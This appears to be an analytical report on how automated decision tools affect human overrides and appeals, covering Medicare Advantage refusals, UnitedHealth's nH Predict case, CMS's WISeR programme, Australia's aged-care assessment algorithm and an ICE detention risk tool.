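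Team leaders normally chose which analyst got which case. In 2023 the agency tried an algorithm that assigned cases based on their complexity, legal deadlines and expected processing time. The algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts and asked managers to distribute those cases. The final sample had 56 analysts with 833 cases from the algorithm and 39 analysts with 572 cases from managers.

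The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the algorithm | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case finished by 31 December 2023 | 40.4% | −5.0 points | −10.1 to +0.1 points |
| Company appealed | 31.4% | 0.0 points | −5.7 to +5.7 points |
| Size of fine | | +7% | −27% to +56% |

The evidence for the fall in completed cases is only moderately strong. The fall is significant at the 10 per cent level, but without adjustments for the type of case and analyst it is 4.3 points and not significant. Ferreira and Cermeño León describe the base of about 40 per cent as the rate in the managers' group, but it is the average of both groups. Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished 44.1 per cent of them on time, compared with 37.8 per cent for the others.

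The managers seem to have used knowledge about their staff that the algorithm lacked. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex one. When the algorithm assigned them, the difference was 3 points and could be due to chance. In one comparison, the slowdown was almost entirely among complex cases, though another test in the same paper showed no significant difference by complexity.

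The agency also showed analysts suggested completion dates for some cases, chosen at random. This raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly when managers had assigned the cases. The gain may partly reflect analysts doing the cases with suggested dates first, but among analysts whose managers assigned their cases, those with more suggested dates also finished more work overall. A prompt that left people free to organise their work therefore did better than a system that took a choice away from them.

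The trial is useful counter-evidence because automation reduced discretion without speeding up decisions or visibly making them worse. An agency that automates to increase throughput may reduce it instead. The result on quality is uncertain, though, because the estimates for fines and appeals are consistent with sizeable changes in either direction and cover only cases that reached a fine or an appeal. If the algorithm delayed the hardest cases, any problems with them wouldn't appear in these figures.

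The managers' task may also have been unusually easy, because they only had to assign cases to analysts outside the algorithm's group. They might have matched people and cases less well with a full team.

The algorithm assigned cases to analysts, who still decided whether the company was at fault, so the trial doesn't test whether officials defer to software. It also doesn't test the effect of losing staff, because the agency had hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog. The decisions affected companies, which are more likely to have lawyers than someone refused food stamps, so their appeal rate may respond less to a confusing or badly reasoned decision.

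### Software, budget cuts and outsourcing

Agencies often introduce software, cut staff and hire contractors at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the harm. Florida, for example, cut staff deeply when it replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires, according to The Nation. If officials there had stopped correcting errors, the staff cuts alone could have explained it.

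Indiana's changes came in stages, so the effects of the new system can be partly separated from those of outsourcing. Most staff moved to the contractor in March 2007, and the contract required IBM to start with the old procedures in every county. The new system arrived later in some counties and never reached the rest. Both groups in Wu and Meyer's comparison had outsourced staff, so outsourcing alone can't explain why enrolment fell further in one of them. The comparison can't measure the effect of outsourcing, because outsourcing affected the whole state.

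The recession is also unlikely to explain the difference. Unemployment had followed similar paths in the two groups of counties before the change. The counties with the new system had more manufacturing jobs, so the downturn may have hit them harder, but that should have raised the number of people on benefits. If so, the system's true effect could be even larger than Wu and Meyer's estimate.

Their comparison measures the combined effect of online forms, call centres, task queues, scanning and less tolerance for mistakes. It can't show what would have happened if Indiana had bought the same software and kept a named caseworker for each family. The Peruvian trial isolates the effect of an algorithm much better, but that algorithm did a manager's job rather than a caseworker's.

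Neither study varies staffing and software separately. An agency could do so by randomly dividing its offices into four groups, with or without the software and with normal or reduced caseloads. If officials catch fewer wrong recommendations only when their caseloads are normal, too little time per case is probably the problem. An agency that already uses the software everywhere could run a simpler trial by lowering the caseloads of randomly chosen officials for a few months. No claimant would get less attention than before, and a rise in correct overrides would show how many errors officials with normal caseloads were missing for lack of time.

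## Medicare Advantage refusals: who appeals and who wins

Private insurers that provide Medicare benefits must report to the US government each year how many requests for care they refuse, how many of those refusals people appeal, and how many they then reverse. Insurers increasingly use software to review requests, so these reports are a rare source of several years of data on appeals in a partly automated system. The share of refusals that people appealed rose between 2019 and 2024.

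Medicare is public health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits under contract. The rest have traditional Medicare, which the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs itself. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for some care, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay, which means the insurer has to agree to pay before the care begins.

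If the insurer refuses, the patient or the provider (such as a doctor or hospital) can ask it to reconsider. If the insurer stands by its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, then the federal courts. The yearly figures cover only the first step, the insurer's own reconsideration.

### Uptake rose by half, then levelled off

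Most of the figures below come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF. Two summaries of earlier KFF reports, Publicnow (2024) and AHA's *KFF* (2025), supply figures for 2022 and 2023.

| Year | Requests | Refused in full or in part | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded in full or in part |
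|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37 million | below 7.4% | 7.5% | over 80% |
| 2022 | 46 million | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 49.8 million | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2024 | 52.8 million | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

The AHA summary gives 42 million requests for 2022, but 46 million fits better with KFF's figure for requests per member. The table leaves out 2020 and 2021, when requests per member were lower, partly because insurers could suspend prior authorisation during the pandemic. More than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded in those years too.

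The rise in uptake is evidence against a general decline in appeals. More mistakes by insurers don't seem to explain it, because they should also have raised the overturn rate, which fell slightly. People, or the providers acting for them, probably became more willing to appeal. The rise could also come from membership shifting between insurers. In 2024, uptake ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS Health, so the national rate can change when one insurer grows faster than another.

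Although people appealed a larger share of refusals, the number that nobody challenged rose from about 3.1 million in 2022 to 3.6 million in 2024, because insurers received more requests and refused a slightly larger share of them.

Figures for 2025 aren't comparable with earlier ones, although they look like a sharp change. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses percentages that the largest insurers posted on their websites. On average, these insurers refused 12 per cent of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. KFF weighted the percentages by membership because insurers didn't have to publish counts.

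This weighting matters because insurers that receive fewer requests per member tend to refuse a larger share of them. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group received 1.0 request per member and refused 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received 3.0 and refused 4.2 per cent. If the two had equal membership, they would together have refused about 6.4 per cent of requests, but averaging their refusal rates by membership would give 8.5 per cent. The 2025 figures also don't include the share of refusals that were appealed, so they can't be used to tell whether that share has started to fall.

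### What happened to 4.1 million refusals

The last two numbers in this table are calculated from KFF's percentages.

| Stage, 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Appeals therefore reversed about 9 per cent of all refusals. If people had appealed the 3.6 million unchallenged refusals and won at the same rate, insurers would have reversed another 2.9 million. That rate may not apply to them, however, because people choose which refusals to appeal.

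The growth in appeals between 2022 and 2024 gives some idea of how strong the cases are among refusals that people nearly appealed. If people had appealed 2024's refusals at the 2022 rate, and won as often, there would have been about 406,000 appeals and 338,000 reversals. There were about 66,000 more appeals and 43,000 more reversals than that. If the mix of refusals was similar in both years, roughly two thirds of the additional appeals succeeded. Many people who only just decided against appealing would therefore probably have won, though this is weak evidence about the millions who never came close to appealing.

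A direct review of refusals is a better guide to those that nobody appeals. The US physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022) reports on a study in which experts for the health department's inspector general re-examined both appealed and unappealed refusals. They judged 13 per cent of prior authorisation refusals to be wrong. Insurers had applied clinical criteria that weren't in Medicare's rules, asked for unnecessary documents, or made mistakes in manual and computerised reviews.

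At that rate, about 530,000 of the refusals in 2024 were wrong. If all 380,000 refusals that insurers overturned were among them, about 150,000 wrong refusals remained, or 4 per cent of those nobody appealed. But some appeals succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. If every successful appeal was like this, all 530,000 wrong refusals would have gone uncorrected, or about 15 per cent of the unappealed ones.

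Both figures assume that insurers were right whenever they upheld a refusal, and both apply an older error rate to 2024. Since the start of that year, insurers have had to use the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which should have removed one source of error. Even so, an error rate of 4 to 15 per cent among unappealed refusals is more plausible than 81 per cent, and would still affect a very large number of patients.

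### The care that people could most easily have won

National totals don't show the large differences between kinds of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests in June 2024 to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, usually after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines these results with those of a companion report on two kinds of more intensive care.

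| Care after a hospital stay | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Average payment per stay in traditional Medicare, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | $43,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | $24,000 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | $16,000 |

People in Medicare Advantage appealed least often where they almost always won. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, had a similar pattern in 2022. Only 1.5 per cent of refusals for medical equipment led to an appeal, although 63.9 per cent of those appeals succeeded. For non-emergency ambulance transport, 19.6 per cent of refusals led to an appeal, and 26.3 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

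Selection probably explains part of this, since success rates will be high if only people with very clear cases appeal. The amount of money at stake may explain some of the rest. In the table, appeals are more common for more expensive stays, and a hospital that would lose $43,000 has more reason to assign staff to an appeal. This is only a guess from three kinds of care, and the figures don't separate appeals by patients from those by providers.

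Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own refusals before the independent reviewer sees them, because a refusal that the reviewer overturns counts against the insurer's published quality rating. Medicaid plans and the plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review, and their overturn rates in 2025 were 47 and 43 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Medicare Advantage. A high overturn rate can therefore reflect an insurer's wish to avoid outside review, as well as mistakes in the first decision.

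An insurer can profit by refusing care at first and paying only when a patient wins an appeal. Suppose it refuses 100 stays in skilled nursing facilities at $16,000 each. At the rates in the table, 18 people appeal and 17 win. The insurer avoids paying about $1.3 million for the other 83 stays, though it may have to pay for some other care instead. These figures don't prove that any insurer does this deliberately, because they would look the same if the first reviewers were working too fast from incomplete files.

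### Why people let a refusal stand

Patients often have to decide whether to appeal before they learn the detailed reasons for a refusal. When coverage of a stay in a skilled nursing facility is about to end, the facility gives the patient a standard notice. The patient gets a fuller explanation only after appealing, according to *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing from UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Patients may also have trouble with the language. In a KFF survey, a quarter of insured adults had trouble understanding specific terms their insurer used.

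Patients may also be too ill to gather records and meet a deadline. But illness is probably less of a barrier when a hospital does the paperwork. People who need long-term care hospitals are among the sickest patients, and refusals of that care led to the most appeals.

The wait for a ruling can discourage patients from appealing. The inspector general found that an initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital. A woman recovering from a broken hip may go home and have her daughter look after her rather than wait, even if she is sure she would win. After two weeks at home, she may no longer need the nursing facility, so a ruling in her favour would not help her.

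Patients who expect to lose have another reason not to appeal, and few probably know that 95 per cent of appeals over nursing-facility admissions succeed. Insurers could test how much this matters by printing their overturn rate on a random half of refusal notices. If many more of the patients who received those notices appealed, pessimism was holding people back; otherwise, effort, illness or the delay would be more likely explanations.

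Published figures can't show whether people challenge automated refusals less often than human ones, because insurers don't report which refusals involved software. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would make them report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as artificial intelligence. Even these figures wouldn't settle the question, because insurers may give software different cases from those they give doctors.

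An experiment could send people identical refusals and tell half of them that a doctor had decided and half that a program had. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the source of a performance score in this way. But their participants were deciding about someone else, and a person who has just lost her own benefit may react differently.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

A court case in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, a program that may have influenced when insurers stopped paying for care. It compares a patient in a skilled nursing facility with similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay, how much therapy she will get and where she will go afterwards. UnitedHealth began using it for its members on 1 July 2019, when the contractor naviHealth started managing their care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth the following year.

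According to UnitedHealth's filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. A coordinator who is unsure whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and can refuse it.

*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's, reports that the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They and other plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on the tool.

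In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court has to determine whether they did. It won't have to decide whether each refusal was medically justified, so a verdict for the plaintiffs wouldn't show how often the tool was wrong.

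Little has been established so far about the effect of nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, either could have caused the increase.

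In June 2024, according to the inspector general, naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers later overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that people appealed, which is strong evidence of a problem with naviHealth's first decisions. But according to UnitedHealth, coordinators stopped using the nH Predict tool for admission requests in May 2023. If so, the tool can't have directly influenced those refusals, and the figures don't show how it affected patients already in a facility.

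The forecast could shorten a stay even if no physician looked at it. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's need for care, although it says they make the final choice by clinical judgment. Suppose two patients stop meeting Medicare's criteria on day 10. The tool predicts a shorter stay for one of them, so the coordinator reviews her on day 12 and the other patient on day 18. A physician applies the same criteria to both, but the first patient loses coverage six days earlier. An early review can also lead to a mistaken refusal that a later one would have avoided. Counting how often physicians departed from the forecast would miss this influence, because the physicians never received a recommendation to override.

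In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care. If the documents show that managers graded staff on how closely stays matched the tool's forecast, that would be evidence of a compliance target rather than erosion. The court did not decide whether the tool was used to make coverage decisions.

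Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members as a class, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their plans. The plaintiffs argue that the company raised it too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

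### WISeR pays contractors for refusals

On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The programme, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 services, including some skin substitutes and pain procedures, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse. It had some reason to expect savings. An earlier prior authorisation programme for ambulance transport saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF.

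Private companies review the requests with AI. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for records about the programme, CMS says that a qualified clinician must review every refusal. The requirement doesn't cover approvals. One company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

A clinician who rejects a recommended refusal costs her employer money. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment when it refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria, unless a later submission or an appeal overturns the refusal. The payment is based on what Medicare usually spends on the service in that region. CMS lowers the rate for companies with poor quality scores, which depend on how promptly and accurately they decide. The reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records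 released to EFF.

A hypothetical example shows why the reduction for poor quality may be too small. A company earns $300 for each refusal that stands. It refuses 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly, and providers get ten of the wrong refusals overturned. The company then earns $297,000, or $267,300 after a 10 per cent reduction. It would have earned $240,000 if it had made only the 800 correct refusals. The wrong refusals are therefore profitable unless CMS finds them or more providers contest them. CMS has other ways to respond, and it required one company, Virtix, to submit a plan to correct its performance.

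According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. For comparison, traditional Medicare refused 22.9 per cent of prior authorisation requests in the 2024 fiscal year, though for different services. Some early refusals may have happened because providers filled in unfamiliar forms incorrectly. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

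EFF's account doesn't include the number of appeals or the programme's override rate, which is how often clinicians changed a recommended refusal into an approval.

Appeal uptake under WISeR will be hard to compare with uptake in Medicare Advantage. A provider can appeal a WISeR refusal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. A surgeon who receives a refusal can therefore submit a new request, cancel the operation, or operate without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Many will avoid operating at that risk, so this rule could keep uptake very low from the start, even if providers are as willing to appeal as before.

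The refusal rate will also change as CMS exempts some providers. Providers with an average approval rate of at least 80 per cent received notice of an exemption on 1 June 2026, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). Removing their mostly approved requests from the count can raise the refusal rate even if reviewers treat the remaining requests exactly as before.

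## When the override is removed outright: Australian aged care and US immigration detention

On 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect, Australia removed assessors' power to change the level of home care that software sets for an older person. Any later fall in these overrides therefore has a legal cause and isn't erosion. The change was less visible because the override button stayed on the screen and officials described the change as a clarification.

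### How the tool sets a level of home care

To use the software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), an assessor visits or phones the applicant, asks about her health and daily life, and enters the answers. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests built into the tool, such as one for memory. An algorithm then assigns the applicant to one of eight levels of ongoing home support, and a second algorithm rates how urgent her case is.

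The health department describes the first algorithm in *Dot points on override* (Blackwood, 2025), a set of internal emails and briefing notes released under freedom-of-information law. The algorithm has three steps. The first covers what the person can do for herself, the second covers how well her existing help meets her needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make her care more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules spell out the first two steps but leave out the regression equations (formulas fitted to data from past assessments) used in the third.

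Assessors can also type notes in their own words, for example that the daughter who does the cooking is about to move away. The algorithm ignores these notes, so they don't affect the level of funding. Officials told a Senate hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

An official called an assessment delegate still approves the result. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't change it. Julia Atkinson of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing replied that the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the entries described the person accurately. The department's *Statement on automated administration actions* lists the level of ongoing home support among its automated decisions.

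### From adjusting the result to accepting it

HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reports that six months before the change, official guidance let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. The department then prepared an email for 31 October, the day before the Act took effect, instructing assessors not to use the override to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. They could still override the tool to recommend a place in residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care.

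The department said it had met assessment organisations to "clarify" when they could override the tool, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. But its talking points described overrides as "now limited" to certain cases. Officials had also prepared an answer to a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

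At the Senate hearing, the department's Greg Pugh said the decision to remove the override was "made by government". The Medical Republic dates this decision to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, although the answers it quotes link that budget to the choice of an algorithm. If the date is right, the government had already decided to remove the override when the May 2025 guide offered it to assessors.

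The override button still worked after 1 November. According to the Blackwood papers, assessors who used it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor overrides and discuss improper ones with the assessors' employers. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Some assessors may therefore have kept changing levels until someone corrected them. In that case, the number of overrides would fall over several months even though the power to override ended on a single day.

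### Nobody has published the number of lost overrides

Officials couldn't tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. The system prompts for a reason each time, so the department should be able to count the overrides. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how often assessors used the override before they lost it. Dutch student-grant officers had largely stopped rejecting the computer's proposals before the law changed, and the same could have happened in Australia.

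The department does count requests for review, which people can make within 28 days of receiving a decision. The later figures below come from Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, and the last row is calculated from the others.

| Since 1 November 2025 | At the Senate hearing | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
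| Decisions changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of those finalised | 13% | 22% |

People made 170 requests in all of 2024–25, or about 14 a month. The monthly number then rose about tenfold, to 141. Politicians and journalists describe the increase as nearly sixfold, but they are comparing a total for about seven months with one for twelve.

The 22 per cent figure probably understates how often people with a valid complaint succeeded. Of the 606 finalised requests, people withdrew 215, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59 per cent of those 224. Liao's categories do not account for the other 65 requests.

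The loss of the override may have caused part of the increase, because an applicant who disagreed with her level could no longer persuade the assessor to change it. But the new Act also changed services and fees, and publicity about the tool may have encouraged people to complain. HelloCare's *Help calls surge 50 per cent amid AI aged care assessment backlash* (2026) reports that more people also sought help from advocacy services.

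Even after the increase, reviews probably replace only a small share of overrides. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they had overridden 2 per cent of them (an invented figure), they would have changed about 330 results a month. Reviews changed about 19 decisions a month between November and early June. A reviewer may also have less freedom than assessors used to have. If the same Rules bind her, she can change the level only by finding that an entry was wrong.

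### The government's case for consistency

The government wanted to reduce differences between assessors. Pugh told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Overall, assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions as many as 60 per cent. Some places may have had frailer applicants, but such a large difference suggests that assessors also applied different standards.

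An override could bring those differences back. Applicants with confident relatives might get a higher level because the relatives argue with the assessor, while someone who lives alone accepts the first result. Being generous to one applicant can also deprive another of a place, because the budget is limited and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. The research on US bail judges and Swedish job counsellors gives the government's position some support, since many of those officials made worse decisions when they departed from an algorithm.

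An algorithm that gives the same answer to everyone with the same entries can still be wrong. If it underestimates how quickly a disease progresses, it will do so for every patient with that disease. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes. These examples don't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many results were right.

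Assessors can also differ in what they enter. They conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by phone, where it may be harder to notice that someone can't get out of a chair. They can adjust the inputs to get a different result, as US child-welfare workers did. Variation between assessors therefore remains after the override is removed, and some of it may move into the data.

The department supports its case with data from more than 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. The Blackwood papers include a review of those data by the consultancy Taylor Fry, which mainly assessed a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. Taylor Fry didn't examine whether the system would be good enough to replace those decisions. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding. Some of the data were sparse. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants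 completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them.

A commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that even experts using well-developed assessment tools can reasonably disagree, and that the algorithm may systematically set lower funding than experts do. To test this, two experts could assess the same applicants without seeing the algorithm's result. The government's case would be stronger if the experts disagreed with each other as often as with the algorithm. An override would be more valuable if they agreed with each other and usually chose a higher level than the algorithm.

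### The Ombudsman and the Senate ask for the override back

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The department had cited trials and consultations as evidence for the tool, but Anderson said these concerned earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. He also found that the department hadn't followed two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them.

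Anderson said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but he said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. The official may have been right that the equations are simple enough to check, but outsiders need access to them to do so.

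The change to the override may also have confused the department. Orange City Life quotes Anderson as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework". But his investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so his report isn't evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong.

One of Anderson's ten recommendations would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The Senate had already passed a bill with a similar aim on 2 July 2026, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Only the governing Labor party voted against it, according to The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*. The bill still needed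 the approval of the House of Representatives, and when Anderson reported in October, assessors still had no legal power to replace the tool's decisions.

Liao says the bill would also require decision notices to explain how the department used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong. According to Aged Care Insite, assessors could overturn a result when the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. If the final law allows only upward changes, the override rate will leave out cases in which the assessor thought the level was too high, as the figure for Spain's VioGén does.

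The Senate committee examining the home-care programme also called for an immediate change in the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms during an assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, which summarises an ABC report. The committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, and the Labor senators reserved their position until the final report. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* gave 24 November 2026 as the date for that final report, but Head Topics reports that the committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027.

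The government prefers a narrower remedy. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, due to report in the first half of that year. Liao describes an escalation pathway in which assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm still decides the funding. That would help when someone has left out or misrecorded a fact, but would be little use to someone whose entries are all correct and whose illness the formula handles badly.

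Even if assessors could refer a case to someone with the power to change the result, they would still have no override themselves. They would have to recognise the case as exceptional, and the applicant might have to wait. That could still be a reasonable compromise if the government wants a small group of specialists to apply the same standard across the country. To judge the arrangement, outsiders would need to know how many cases assessors refer, how many results change and how long the decisions take.

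### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also changed outcomes by removing an option, but the option was a recommendation its risk tool could make, and officers kept the power to override the tool. By early 2013, ICE was using this tool, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), nationwide to help officers decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment* (Noferi and Koulish, 2014) gives an early account of it. The RCA rated a person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, then recommended detention or release, or left the choice to a supervisor. Officers could depart from the recommendation unless the law required detention regardless of risk.

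ICE changed the tool's settings over the following years. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish argue that the changes made it more likely to recommend detention. In 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release. The tool could still rate someone as low-risk, but it could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

According to figures from *Velesaca v. Decker*, a 2020 federal lawsuit over ICE's New York office, the office released about 47 per cent of the people the tool rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 per cent from June 2017 to September 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that the office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. The judge found that they were likely to succeed and issued a preliminary injunction.

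The software setting could have reduced releases by itself. Kentucky's recommendation to waive money bail may have protected judges from blame, and an ICE officer who released someone after 2017 no longer had that protection. But President Trump had ordered broader immigration enforcement in January 2017, and a no-release policy in New York would have reduced releases even with the old software. Averages over several years can't separate these causes. Monthly figures would help, because a fall in releases in February would point to the new enforcement policy, while a fall right after the software update would point to the setting.

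The officers' override rate could have improved while this was happening. In the example below, the numbers of releases match the New York percentages, and the other figures are invented.

| For every 100 people rated low-risk | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 60 | 0 |
| Tool recommends detention | 40 | 40 |
| Tool refers the case without a recommendation | 0 | 60 |
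| Officers release | 47 | 3 |
| Officers depart from a recommendation | 23 | 0 |
| Override rate | 23% | 0% |

Before the change, officers detain 18 of the 60 people whom the tool would release, and release 5 of the 40 whom it would detain. Afterwards they release only three people, all from the group without a recommendation. Neither these releases nor the detentions of the other 57 people in that group count as overrides, because there was no recommendation to override. A manager who saw only the override rate would think that officers had come to agree with the tool completely, and would miss that releases had fallen from 47 to 3.

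An agency can also make this change in several steps. If it makes the tool slightly stricter about recommending release every few months, officers who already prefer detention will disagree with it less after each update. On a yearly chart, officers would appear to be slowly learning to trust the tool. A researcher could check for this by running the old and new versions on the same sample of cases. If the recommendations differ, changes to the tool may explain at least part of the fall in overrides.

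### Telling a withdrawal from gradual decline

Withdrawing the override should produce a sudden drop in its use at a known date, while erosion should appear as a gradual decline. Annual figures can hide the difference. For example, if an office handles the same number of cases every month and its override rate falls from 10 per cent in the first year to 5 per cent in the second, the cause could be a rule that ended overrides on 1 July of the second year or a steady decline in their use.

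| Override rate | Withdrawal on 1 July | Steady decline |
|---|---|---|
| First year, average | 10% | 10% |
| Second year, average | 5% | 5% |
| June of the second year | 10% | 5.2% |
| July of the second year | 0% | 4.8% |

With monthly data, a researcher can estimate the two effects together:

override rate in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D*.

Here *a* is the starting rate and *b* is the monthly trend. *D* is 0 before the change and 1 from that month on, so *c* measures the sudden drop. In the withdrawal example, *b* is 0 and *c* is −10 percentage points. In the steady decline, *b* is about −0.42 points a month and *c* is 0. Real data could show both a trend and a sudden drop, for instance if officials were already overriding less when the government removed the option. The month of the change has to come from a law, manual or software log, because a researcher who searches the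 data for the biggest drop will usually find one even if the option was not removed.

National figures can make a sudden change look gradual when offices adopt it at different times. If ten equally busy offices each lose the override in a different month, the national override rate falls in ten small steps. Aligning the offices' figures by the month each lost the override would show the sudden drop. The Australian department promised gentle enforcement, which is harder to account for because individual assessors could stop using the override on different dates. A researcher would then need to know when each organisation's staff received the new instructions.

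The measured decline also depends on which overrides a researcher counts. Australian assessors can still override the tool to recommend residential care, so their total override rate need not fall to zero. If 8 per cent of assessments once ended in a change of home-support level and 4 per cent in another permitted override, removing the first kind would cut the total from 12 to 4 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the total could mistake this for a partial erosion of judgment, when one type of override had disappeared and the other had not changed.

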